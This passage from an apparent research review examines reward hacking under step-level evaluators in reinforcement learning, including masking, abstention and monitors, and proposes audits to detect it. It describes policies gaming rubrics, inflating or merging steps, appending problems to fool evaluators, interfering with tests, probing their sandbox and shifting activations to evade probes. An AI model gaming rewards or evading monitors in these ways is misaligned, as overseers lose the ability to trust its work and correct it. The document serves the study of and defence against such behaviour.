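*SWE-Master* (2026), which describes another coding agent, masks every run in which the container (a type of sandbox) fails to start, so that hardware faults don't affect what the policy learns. This is reasonable, because the policy can hardly cause a failure that happens before its first action. But it can cause many later ones, for example by filling the disk, starting a command that never ends or producing more output than the grader can read. If the developers mask those runs as well, the policy does better by crashing than by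 failing. In the group of eight, a failed run has an advantage of −0.58, while a masked crash has 0.

In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) train agents on AppWorld. They drop runs with infrastructure faults before computing the group's mean, but give 0 to failures the agent caused. They acknowledge that they can't always tell the two apart, and they did not measure whether the dropped runs became more common or riskier during training.

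Crashes bear more directly on safety than long answers do, because the action that causes a crash may itself be harmful. In 25 of its environments, *Avalon-M1* found agents probing the platform they ran on instead of working on the task. In one environment built around a hacking exercise, this happened in 23 of 146 sessions. The paper also describes agents whose actions ended their own sessions, and notes that developers can retry or drop lost sessions. If probing crashes a session and the developers drop it, the probing goes unpunished. These audits show that such behaviour occurs, but not that masking makes it more frequent.

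### Qualities that a rubric leaves out

An evaluator can also score every response and still miss many of the qualities that matter, because its rubric has no criteria for them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what happens to those qualities.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, about 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own rubric. A judge had to decide whether the response met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. For each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. The gold check was a panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that took no part in training.

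The panel first applied the same rubrics as the training judges, to check whether those judges were awarding credit correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that a policy had newly satisfied according to its training judge, and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The judges had scored these criteria wrongly rather than leaving them unscored, typically by giving credit when a response met only part of a criterion or implied a point without stating it.

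For qualities outside the rubric, the more relevant test is what the panel thought of the responses without it. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the original on 78.4%. The panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained model got worse:

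| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved, which is what the rubrics mostly measured. Mahmoud and colleagues classified nearly 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, and 8.6% was for avoiding something, such as false or invented claims. During training, the share of "include" criteria that the responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

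Longer responses probably account for much of this. The average response grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Among responses to the same question, those that satisfied more of the "include" criteria also tended to be longer and to contain more claims, including more false ones. But the proportion of false claims barely changed. The policy seems to have said more at about the same accuracy, which gains credit for each required fact and loses little for each error.

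A stronger judge reduced the damage but did not remove it. With the weak judge, overall quality, rated without the rubric, fell by 2.26 points on medical questions and 1.65 on science questions. With the stronger judge, it fell by 0.95 and 0.31 points. Even in the science run with the stronger judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original on overall quality.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no panel. They show the policy the rubric, have it write responses, and measure how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. With the weak judge, this gap stopped closing partway through training, around when the panel's rubric scores peaked, while the training judge's scores kept rising. Developers could use this to decide when to stop training. But the gap measures progress towards the rubric, so it can't reveal a decline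 in something the rubric omits.

These results come from only one training run per configuration, and they show only a correlation between the rubric weights and the decline. The researchers did not train on rebalanced rubrics to see whether quality would recover. The instructions for judging without the rubric were also not neutral, because they told the panel to count false claims and to prefer a short accurate answer to a long list with several errors. A panel with different instructions might have rated the longer answers higher, although it is hard to attribute a fall of almost 3 points in conciseness to the instructions alone.

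This also differs from routing because the rubric for each question was fixed, so the policy could not remove a criterion. It pursued what the rubric rewarded and neglected what the rubric left out, like the robot that cleans only the attic. This kind of neglect can happen without any intent to hide anything, and a better-worded rubric could in principle fix it.

The safety results are the closest the experiment comes to measuring risk. Safety disclaimers made up 8.4% of the rubric weight, and the share of those criteria that responses met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. The panel's safety rating fell slightly, by 0.15 points. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, the rating rose by 0.03. The policy had learned to include the warnings that the rubric rewarded, but its answers became neither noticeably safer nor much more dangerous. The experiment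 therefore shows neglect of quality far more clearly than any growth in risk.

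## Do policies learn to exploit step scores and escape a judge's penalties?

When an evaluator scores individual steps, a policy can raise its reward by changing the steps, for example by writing more of them or favouring a kind that scores well. Several research groups have seen this in training. Their evaluators could not abstain, so none of the experiments shows routing. But some experiments used weights or masks, and their results are more direct evidence about relevance weights than results from truncated answers or incomplete rubrics.

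### Thinking without solving

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) first trained a process reward model on PRM800K, so that it tended to give correct steps positive scores and incorrect steps negative ones. They then trained three language models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. The usual way to value a step is to add its score to the scores of all later steps. With this method, one model's training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, its average accuracy on five benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training.

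In one response from their training data, the policy wrote three steps of thinking about how to approach the problem, then six steps of solution, and made its first mistake in the fifth step. Without the comparison with other responses, the sum gave the three thinking steps advantages of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82. All six solution steps had negative advantages, even the two with high scores, because low scores followed them. The update made thinking more likely and solving less likely, and the policy learned to think about problems without solving them.

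A system that sums step scores weighted by relevance would have the same weakness, since the policy could write more steps that get both a high score and a high weight. Dividing by the sum of the weights limits the gain, because the resulting average cannot exceed the highest step score. But extra easy steps would still dilute the effect of a bad one, as neutral steps do in SeekJudge.

### One step or none

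In other settings, the policies wrote almost no steps. One version of the algorithm subtracted the average step score in the other responses from each step's score. Suppose that average is 0.2 and two responses each have step scores that add up to 0.8. The first step's advantage, which includes all later steps, is 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = +0.4 in a two-step response, but 0.8 − 6 × 0.2 = −0.4 in a six-step response. The policy learned to write its whole solution as one very long step. Cheng and colleagues avoided this with a baseline that does not depend on the number of steps.

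Coverage would not reveal this problem. When the whole solution is a single step and the evaluator scores it, coverage is 100%, even though one score is no longer step-by-step feedback.

The other failure was a response with no real steps, such as "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or an empty text. The process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point. It gave these responses high scores, apparently because they contain no errors and the model had no information about whether a solution would follow. A reward for the correct final answer helps, because such responses never earn it.

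### Letting the worst step decide

Cheng and colleagues' remedy, called PURE, is a minimum rule: a response is worth only as much as its worst step. Every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst score as its return. Later steps receive zero, because they did not lead to the mistake. To implement this, the researchers replace each score rᵢ with

rᵢ* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T),

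and then add up the new scores as before. The fraction is in effect a relevance weight that grows as the score falls. For steps scored 1, 1, 1 and 0, with T at 0.1 as in their training runs, the bad step gets 99.99% of the weight. Under the Step-GRPO formula described earlier, it would get about 0.9%.

In the example with three thinking steps, this weighting makes all nine advantages negative, even with a milder T of 1, so thinking without solving is no longer rewarded. The first wrong step has the most negative advantage.

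The minimum rule kept training stable for over 200 updates. The model that had collapsed under the sum reached an average accuracy of 49.3% with step scores alone and 48.3% with rewards for correct answers alone. On one benchmark, training with step scores matched the accuracy of answer rewards in about 30% as many updates. Combining step scores with correct answers for a tenth of the problems gave an average of 53.3%, but 4.5 points of its 5-point lead over answer rewards came from the AMC23 benchmark. Cheng and colleagues report each run's best checkpoint, so their results leave out any later decline.

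With step scores alone, reward hacking returned at update 270 as empty or irrelevant responses, and some reward hacking occurred in every experiment of this kind. Even the combined reward failed in one run, when the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores. Long, repetitive responses that still ended in correct answers began to appear, and training collapsed within five updates. The researchers tried giving zero reward to responses that a repetition detector flagged, but the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

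A better process reward model may also delay hacking. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, trained one without human labels, using a language model's own probabilities to find the most likely position of the first error in each solution. Policies still exploited its scores, but less often and less severely than those of a model trained on human labels for the same solutions.

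The minimum rule makes it hard to compensate for a bad step that the evaluator scores. But if the evaluator abstains on the only bad step, the total rises to the score of the next-worst step, so the policy gains much more from the abstention than it would with an ordinary mean. These experiments could not show this drawback.

### Splitting and merging steps

*SPARK* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of using step verdicts. Its evaluator is a language model that doesn't see the right answer. It explains whether each step of a solution is correct, labels the step, and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. The policy, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, writes 16 solutions to each problem, and GRPO compares them.

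Let y be the overall verdict (1 or 0), n the number of steps and k the number that the evaluator marks correct.

| Method | How it works | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Process-Aware | The reward is y, and every step gets the same advantage | 41.1% |
| Step-Augmented | The reward is 0.4 · k/n + 0.6 · y, and every step gets the same advantage | Lowest of the four |
| Global Step-Reward | Each step's advantage is 0.8 times the Process-Aware advantage plus 0.2 times a separate step advantage | 41.2% |
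| Selective Advantage | Each step gets the Process-Aware advantage, or zero if its verdict disagrees with the sign of that advantage | 44.0% |

The averages cover three sets of mathematics problems. Training on the true answers gave 38%.

Policies learned to exploit even the simplest method. At first, they learned to fail the problem and then append a different one that they could solve. The evaluator judged the appended problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the benchmarks fell to near zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by giving zero reward to any response with more than one answer or with text after the answer. The failure resembles routing in that the policy found a way to keep the evaluator from judging bad work that was in full view.

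The Step-Augmented reward led to *step inflation*, in which the policy splits simple operations into many small steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later, with separate steps for restating the question and for minor algebra. With one wrong step, the share of correct steps (k/n) is 94.7% in a 19-step solution and 97.4% in a 39-step one. The difference adds only 0.01 to the reward, but GRPO can magnify it. If all 16 solutions have the same overall verdict, their rewards differ only in the share of correct steps. If that share is 94.7% for half of them and 97.4% for the other half, their advantages are −1 and +1.

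*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes similar padding in a model trained to write critiques. When the reward measured how many points from a human critique the model covered, the model wrote too many critiques. When the researchers changed the measure to penalize irrelevant points, the model eventually repeated the same critique many times. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

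Global Step-Reward had the opposite effect, *step reduction*. Policies learned to put the whole solution into one step, as they had with Cheng and colleagues' step-by-step baseline. In a solution with n steps, each correct step earns 1/n and each incorrect one −1/n. The algorithm normalises these rewards over all steps of all solutions, and a step's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards from that step on. For example, if one solution has ten correct steps and another has the same content in a single step, the ten steps earn 0.1 each, the single step earns 1, and the mean over all eleven is 0.18. After normalisation, the single step has an advantage of +3.16, while the first step of the ten-step solution has −3.16, although both solutions are entirely correct.

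These two failures carry over to any relevance weighting that lets the policy decide where steps begin and end. The policy has an incentive to produce more steps when step scores are averaged, and fewer when a baseline is subtracted from each step's score. Fixed step boundaries, such as one tool call per step, would make both incentives harder to exploit, though the policy can still add needless calls.

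### When the mask stops working

Selective Advantage is the closest of these methods to a relevance weight. It multiplies each step's advantage by 1 or 0, depending on the evaluator's verdict:

| | Step marked correct | Step marked incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Solution did better than its group | Reinforced | Masked |
| Solution did worse than its group | Masked | Discouraged |

The aim is to avoid punishing good steps in failed solutions and rewarding bad steps in successful ones. A bad step in a successful solution is then neither reinforced nor punished. This happens in DRACO, for example, when a step fails every criterion that cites it.

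The method scored about 3 points higher than Process-Aware rewards. The benchmarks include two years of AIME with 30 problems each, so the gap corresponds to fewer than three AIME problems. Rahman and colleagues do not report how much results vary between training runs.

Without a penalty on the number of steps, the policy inflated its step count even more than it did with the Step-Augmented reward. The evaluator had trouble with very long solutions and marked few of their steps incorrect. Rahman and colleagues conclude that nearly all steps then kept their advantages, which made the mask pointless. They do not define the step penalty or state whether the run that reached 44.0% used one.

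That explanation fits successful solutions, but the formula affects failed ones differently. In a failed solution, a step marked correct gets zero advantage, so an evaluator that marks almost every step correct masks almost the whole solution. Suppose 4 of 16 solutions succeed, which gives each failed one an advantage of −0.58. If a failed solution has ten steps of equal length and the evaluator marks one incorrect, a tenth of the text receives that penalty. With forty such steps and still only one marked incorrect, the share falls to a fortieth. The policy can therefore avoid most of the penalty for failure by writing solutions that are hard to check, which may be part of why the number of steps kept growing.

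This is probably the best evidence that a policy can learn to defeat a weighting scheme by changing the form of its steps. It does not establish routing, because the evaluator scored every step, the padding was harmless, and nobody used a gold check to test whether worse reasoning had collected in the masked steps.

### A fixed weight on step scores

Long agent tasks show a similar pattern. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers with a set of media tools. A judge scored each turn, and the advantage of a turn was

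A = A_outcome + λ · A_process,

where λ is the weight of the judge's score relative to the score of the finished edit. With λ fixed at 0.5, the judge's scores improved tool use at first. Later the policy reasoned at excessive length and made redundant tool calls. Its process rewards kept rising while it completed fewer tasks and its outcome scores fell.

In another run, the researchers kept λ at 0.5 for the first 20 of 50 updates, lowered it to zero over the next 10 and left it there. The average score on held-out tasks was 0.447, compared with 0.413 when they trained on outcomes alone and 0.284 before training. Training with a fixed λ did worse than training on outcomes alone on three of the four kinds of task.

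From update 30 onward, step scores had no weight on any turn, yet the early gains lasted. This is mildly encouraging for abstention, but the weight λ was the same for every turn and the policy could not affect it. The policy therefore could not shift toward turns with lower weight, so the experiment shows the harm of relying on a judge for too long, but not the effect of unequal weights.

### Penalties for flagged behaviour

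To stop an agent from deleting files, a developer would use an evaluator to penalise bad behaviour as well as reward good work. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that penalising a model when a judge sees reward hacking in its reasoning can fail to stop the hacking and instead make the reasoning less revealing. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) builds on this finding.

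Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, in three environments with flawed rewards. In the coding environment, the model could interfere with the tests that checked its program. In the medical environment, it got partial credit for agreeing with a patient's mistaken guess. In the third, it wrote short biographies, and the reward gave so much weight to detail that inventing facts raised the score. The model found each flaw without being prompted to. The researchers ran every experiment with ten random seeds.

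They added a *monitor*, an evaluator that looks only for reward hacking. The monitor was either a judge or a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. In the coding environment, a program that passed the tests earned 3 points and one that compiled earned 0.5. A response lost 3 points if the monitor flagged it.

In most runs, the policy still learned to hack, and it learned to present its hacks in ways the judge tended to accept. It first exploited the probe's existing errors, and later its internal activations shifted so that the probe missed more hacks.

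In three of the runs, the judge's accuracy dropped by 43% during training. Three other judges that were not used in those runs lost 30% to 34% on the same responses. Passing difficult cases to a second judge may therefore help less than that judge's accuracy before training suggests. Using a more capable judge for training did help, however. Four judges had similar accuracy beforehand, but the more capable ones lost less of it and allowed less hacking.

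### Random errors and errors with a pattern

Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by flipping a random share of the true labels. The policy can't learn to evade such a monitor, because the monitor's errors don't depend on the response. Simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy did at least as well as equally or more accurate real monitors, both at suppressing hacking and at preserving honest performance.

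The researchers explain the result for 90% accuracy by comparing expected rewards. A successful hack earns 3.5 points but loses 3 if the monitor flags it, so it averages 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time and averages 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. The table extends this calculation to the other monitors, using the real monitors' error rates before training.

| Monitor | Hacks flagged | Honest attempts flagged | Expected reward for hacking | Expected reward for honest work |
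|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge, 86% accurate | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe, 76% accurate | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

The 90% monitor caught far more hacks from the start than the judge and the probe did, so the 70% monitor is a better comparison. Hacking earns 0.75 points more than honest work under the 70% monitor and almost the same as honest work under the judge. If error rates stayed constant, the judge should deter hacking better, yet the 70% monitor did at least as well. This is probably because the judge's errors followed a pattern, so the policy could learn to produce more of the hacks that the judge missed.

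The same reasoning applies to abstention. If an abstained step scores zero by default, abstaining on a bad step removes the penalty just as missing a hack does, and the policy can learn to cause abstentions only if they follow a pattern. Wong and colleagues tested errors on whole responses, not abstentions on steps, but their result is the strongest experimental support so far for the view that gaps in a judge's coverage are worse when they follow a pattern than when the same number occur at random.

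### Penalising or dropping flagged responses

Developers can use a monitor's output in several ways, and Wong and colleagues compared three:

- A *proportional penalty* grows with the monitor's score, so nearly every response loses something.
- A *threshold penalty* takes away a fixed amount when the score is above a threshold.
- *Screening* drops flagged responses, which means that the algorithm masks them and leaves them out of the group's mean and standard deviation. In the earlier experiments on length, truncated responses got the same treatment in one of the three rules.

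The more a monitor contributed to the reward, the less the policies hacked. Small or infrequent penalties had little effect because hacking still increased the reward on balance. But a stronger penalty also gave the policy more incentive to change how the monitor judged it. With a proportional penalty at double weight, 40% of runs collapsed into useless responses, many of which made no attempt at the problem. The monitor had mistakenly penalised many honest attempts, so a useless response that it didn't flag earned more reward than a failed attempt that it flagged.

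Screening put the least pressure on the policy. With a probe, the policy's activations did not shift to avoid detection, but the policy still exploited errors the probe had made from the beginning. With a judge, screening showed no benefit.

Even when Wong and colleagues dropped every response that the true labels identified as a reward hack, hacking took over in 4 of 10 runs. The labels counted a response as a hack only if it interfered with the tests and got credit for a wrong program, so responses that interfered with the tests but also solved the problem stayed in training, as did failed attempts at interference.

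A small example shows how this can reinforce interference with the tests. Suppose the policy writes eight responses. Three are hacks, which the algorithm drops. One solves the problem but also interferes with the tests, and earns 3.5. Four are honest failures that compile and earn 0.5 each. The remaining five rewards have a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 1.2, so the response that interferes has an advantage of +2 and each honest failure has −0.5. Training then reinforces the interference along with the solution, and no response in the group is penalized for interfering.

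This result applies to relevance weights better than the study's other results do, because a weight of zero also removes a bad step's score without discouraging the step. In the file-deletion example, masking the deletion would keep the update from reinforcing that particular command but would not discourage deletions. Similar steps that the evaluator judged acceptable could still teach the policy to delete files. When an evaluator correctly identifies a step as harmful, a penalty is safer than a zero weight if the evaluator is hard to fool.

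Wong and colleagues then combined the changes that worked best: a lower threshold that flags more responses, easier training problems, and either a stronger judge or screening with a probe. Easier problems help because honest work then earns more reward. In the coding environment without a monitor, hacking took over in all ten runs on the standard problems but in only 60% of runs on the easiest set. In the medical environment, the combined changes reduced unwarranted agreement with patients to the level of a model trained without the flaw. In the biography environment, the improved judge stopped the model from inventing facts, while the improved probe reduced invention by only about 9 percentage points. The researchers found no intervention that eliminated hacking without some loss of performance.

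In one run in the coding environment, the policy became harder to monitor just by learning to avoid false alarms. The probe had a low threshold and flagged about 60% of responses at the start, all of them by mistake, because the policy never began to hack. By the end of training the probe flagged almost none, partly because the policy had shifted its activations. When the researchers tested the probe on known hacks, the share it caught had fallen from 89% to 48%. An evaluator that wrongly penalises many harmless steps might similarly train a policy to make its steps unscorable well before any of them are harmful.

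## How can a shift of risk into unscored steps be detected?

An evaluator's own figures can improve while the policy becomes more dangerous. The invented figures below describe 10,000 steps before training and 10,000 after. The percentages are the shares of steps that a perfect gold check would count as risky, not the evaluator's error rates.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 95% | 80% |
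| Risky among scored steps | 3% (285 of 9,500) | 1% (80 of 8,000) |
| Risky among unscored steps | 5% (25 of 500) | 25% (500 of 2,000) |
| Risky among all steps | 3.1% (310) | 5.8% (580) |

The share of risky steps fell by two-thirds among the scored steps, although it nearly doubled overall. The proportion of risky steps that went unscored rose from 8% before training to 86% afterwards. The number of risky steps fell by 205 among the scored steps and rose by 475 among the unscored ones, so a shift from scored to unscored steps can't explain the whole increase. The only sign of the problem in the evaluator's figures is the drop in coverage, which could also mean that the tasks got harder.

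Shares of steps can also mislead because policies sometimes add unnecessary steps. If the trained policy added 10,000 harmless steps to these runs, its 580 risky steps would make up only 2.9% of the total, a smaller share than before training. Developers should therefore also count risky steps per task.

### Bounds without an audit

Let c be the coverage, s the share of risky steps among the scored ones, and u the unknown share among the unscored ones. The total share is

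t = c·s + (1 − c)·u.

The share of unscored steps that are risky, u, can be anything from 0 to 1. The share of all steps that are risky, t, therefore lies between c·s and c·s + (1 − c), where c is coverage and s is the share of scored steps that are risky. If coverage is 80% and 2% of scored steps are risky, between 1.6% and 21.6% of all steps are risky. Scoring more runs at the same coverage doesn't narrow this range, because its width is the share of unscored steps.

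For the policy in the table, the bounds are 2.85% to 7.85% before training and 0.8% to 20.8% after. These ranges overlap, so the evaluator's figures can't show whether risk rose or fell.

### Why unscored steps are not missing at random

Assuming that unscored steps resemble scored ones would narrow the bounds, but the assumption can be badly wrong. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) treats abstentions as missing data and estimates how well a classifier would do if it could not abstain. In one simulation, two classifiers abstained on the cases closest to their decision boundaries. The first classifier's accuracy was 86% both on the cases it answered and on all cases, but the second's fell from 81% on the cases it answered to 74% on all cases.

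Their method requires two conditions. Among cases with the same input, abstention must not depend on how good the hidden prediction is. Every input must also have some chance of getting a prediction, because a classifier that always abstains on one kind of input could be arbitrarily bad at it without anyone noticing.

Step evaluators can easily break both conditions. If a judge's abstention depends only on its input text, the first condition holds for steps with identical text. But a developer would probably compare steps by a few recorded features, such as which tool the policy used. Among file deletions, the vaguely described ones may be more likely both to go unscored and to be harmful, so comparing deletions with other deletions wouldn't remove the bias. Routing would strengthen this association between harm and going unscored. A judge with a fixed confidence threshold also breaks the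 second condition if it always abstains on a certain wording.

### What a random audit adds

The remedy is to pick unscored steps at random and apply the gold check to them. Suppose a developer checks 300 unscored steps and finds none that are risky. If the true share of risky steps were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

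*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives this formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the side effect in question. If the evaluator scores 80% of steps and 2% of those are risky, an upper limit of 1% for the unscored steps means that at most about 1.6% + 0.2 × 1% = 1.8% of all steps are risky. Without an audit, the limit would be 21.6%, because every unscored step could be risky. If an audit covered only 30 steps and found none risky, the upper limit would be 9.5% for the unscored steps and 3.5% for all steps.

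For the trained policy in the table, an audit of 300 unscored steps would find about 75 risky ones. The 95% interval for the total would be roughly 4.8% to 6.8%, above the 3.1% from before training.

A clean audit is weaker evidence if the gold check misses risky steps. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, warns against concluding from "zero events detected" that a treatment is harmless, and recommends asking how thorough the detection was and how many patients took part. If the gold check catches only half of the risky steps, the upper limit doubles to about 2%. Steps from the same run also tend to be similar, so 300 steps from 10 runs provide much weaker evidence than one step from each of 300 runs.

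Even a limit of 1% may be too high for destructive actions. A policy that takes 100,000 steps a day, 20% of them unscored, could take 200 risky unscored steps a day and stay within that limit. The 2% figure for scored steps comes from the evaluator, so the audit should include some scored steps to check it.

Developers can audit different kinds of step at different rates. They could check half of the unscored deletions and 2% of the unscored file reads, then count each audited deletion as 2 steps and each audited read as 50. A model that predicts risk from the scored steps can make the estimate more precise, but it shouldn't replace the audit. When Choe and colleagues relied on flexible prediction models alone, their 95% intervals missed the true difference between two classifiers in 64% to 91% of 1,000 simulations. Correcting the predictions with weighted observations reduced the miss rate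 to the intended 5%, and the intervals were about half as wide as those from weighting alone.

### Track abstention by step type and checkpoint

The easiest check is for the developer to record, at each checkpoint, how often the evaluator abstains on each type of step and for which reason. This requires no gold labels. Overall coverage is too coarse to reveal the shift, because if deletions make up 2% of steps and abstention on them rises from 10% to 60%, overall coverage falls by only one percentage point. The developer should classify steps by the commands the policy ran, because vague descriptions from the policy could also mislead a classifier that reads them.

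Developers can also estimate in advance which gaps need the most attention. Lyu and colleagues used a measure called exposure for junk answers, which multiplies how often the starting policy writes a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Of the 36 main runs, 12 had an exploit, and exposure predicted the first one in all 12. The researchers needed about 4,000 sampled responses, about 5% of what a training run uses, to estimate how often each starting policy produced each pattern.

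They then recorded predictions before ten more runs. In six of these, they had added only two patterns to the fine-tuning data, and exposure correctly predicted both the first exploit and the range of updates in which it began. In the other four, a rule blocked one pattern, and exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of them. Blocking the pattern that had come first in an earlier run delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 updates, because the policy began exploiting another pattern.

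Exposure might work for abstention too, but this inference is untested. A gap's exposure would be how often the policy takes a risky step in a certain form, multiplied by the share of those steps the evaluator abstains on. Suppose that in 1,000 runs the policy makes 40 plainly described risky deletions, and the evaluator abstains on 10% of them. The policy also makes 10 vaguely described ones, and the evaluator abstains on 80% of those. The exposures are 4 and 8 unscored deletions, so the vaguely described ones are the greater concern even though they are rarer.

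The analogy has limits. A junk answer that the judge accepted earned the full reward, while an unscored step earns only its default value and whatever it adds to the outcome reward. Exposure also predicted only the first exploit. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often took over later.

### Audit unscored steps at every checkpoint

Regular audits during training, unlike a single audit at the end, can show when a problem began and whether it is still growing. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a gold check every 20 updates while training Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the gold judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token. Both judges graded the same answers to separate benchmark questions.

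For the largest model on medical questions, the gold score and the training judge's score rose together until about update 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The gold score then fell while the judge's score climbed to 72%, and the gap widened from 29 to as much as 44 percentage points. On science questions, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak.

Yang and colleagues examined how the gap between the training and gold scores changed, rather than its size. A training judge that was merely generous would add a constant amount to its scores, which can't explain why the gold score fell as the training score rose. The comparison could still be misleading if the gold judge's own errors changed with the policy, so they also examined which criteria the training judge wrongly credited.

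Their judges marked every criterion, so the gap measures false credit, not routing. To look for routing, a developer would compute two gaps at each checkpoint. The first is between the evaluator's score and the gold score on scored steps, and the second is between the default value and the gold score on unscored steps. If the second gap grows while the first stays flat, the policy is earning more undeserved reward from steps the evaluator skips.

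### Rescore with the weights removed

An evaluator that gives a step a relevance weight of zero may still have marked it as bad. If the developer stores those marks, computing a plain mean with equal weights takes almost no extra computation. If the weighted mean rises further above the plain mean during training, bad marks are collecting on steps with little weight. An evaluator that abstains below a confidence threshold can store its best guess for the same comparison. A "not applicable" comes with no mark, so those steps need a broader rubric or a gold check.

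Yang and colleagues stored full scores but computed the reward from only part of the rubric. Their method, Rubric Dropout, removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from each question's rubric at every update, and it removes the same criteria for all responses to that question. The judge still marks every criterion in a single call, so the full score remains available for comparison. This resembles random abstention, because the policy has no information about which criteria will count.

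Removing about half of the criteria reduced the late decline. Averaged over updates 400 to 600, the largest model's gold score was 30.1% instead of 28.2% on medical questions, and 57.4% instead of 50.4% on science questions. The share of criteria that the training judge credited but the gold judge rejected fell from 40.4% to 37.2% on medical questions and from 37.3% to 29.5% on science questions. The full-rubric reward on the training questions barely changed.

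Results for smaller models were less consistent, and the smallest gained nothing on medical questions at this dropout rate. Each condition was run only once. Removing similarly worded criteria together helped further at every model size, probably because a near-duplicate of a removed criterion otherwise keeps rewarding the same shortcut.

Yang and colleagues tested POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the responses in a group differ. Its average gold score on medical questions was 27.0%, below the 28.2% for ordinary training, which left the rubric unchanged. They suggest that POW3R concentrated the reward on the criteria that the policy was learning to game. This is only one run, but it is a reason to be wary of weights that depend on what the policy writes.

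### Compare confidence with accuracy

Stored guesses can also show whether an evaluator had good reason to abstain. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) studies companies that abuse abstention, such as a lender that labels certain applicants "uncertain" to avoid rejecting them openly. The paper's attack, Mirage, retrains a classifier to report low confidence for a chosen group while still giving the right labels.

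In one experiment, a classifier sorted photographs into 20 categories, and Mirage targeted willows within the category of trees. It pushed the classifier's confidence on willows towards about 19%, but the classifier still labelled 92% of them correctly. Overall accuracy fell by less than 0.1 percentage points, so an accuracy test would not have detected the attack.

A calibration test can detect such a shift, because predictions made with 19% confidence should be right only about 19% of the time. Under the attack, the expected calibration error rose from 0.07 to 0.18, and it was 0.58 within the targeted range of confidence. Rabanser and colleagues add a cryptographic proof that lets an outside auditor verify the calculation without seeing the model. But the test needs reference data from the affected group, and the attack was harder to detect when the reference set contained fewer such examples.

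In routing, the policy's wording would lower the evaluator's confidence without anyone retraining the evaluator to be unsure, but the calibration test still applies. If the evaluator abstains on a set of deletions at 55% confidence, but 90% of its stored guesses are right, most of those abstentions were unnecessary. The reference set must include steps from the current policy, because an older set may contain no vaguely described deletions. The test would miss a policy that learned to take steps that really are hard to judge, because the evaluator's low confidence would then be accurate.

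### Give one frozen evaluator old and new steps

The abstention rate can rise because the policy has changed or because the evaluator has, for example when its threshold is refit during training. To tell which, developers can save a copy of the evaluator at the start of training and run it on steps from the old and new policies on the same tasks. If the saved copy abstains on 5% of the old steps and 20% of the new ones, the policy's steps have changed. If it abstains on 5% of both while the current evaluator abstains on 20% of both, the evaluator has changed.

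The starting policy can also serve as a baseline for other measures. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) cut off a model's reasoning at several points, make it answer, and measure how early its answers earn the reward. A model that exploits a leaked answer needs very little reasoning, even if it writes a long and plausible explanation. They flag a response as hacking when it earns the reward earlier than the starting policy did on average. On mathematics problems with leaked answers, this method detected hacking with an F1 score near 1 (where 1 means no misses and no false alarms), compared with about 0.7 for a language model that read the reasoning.

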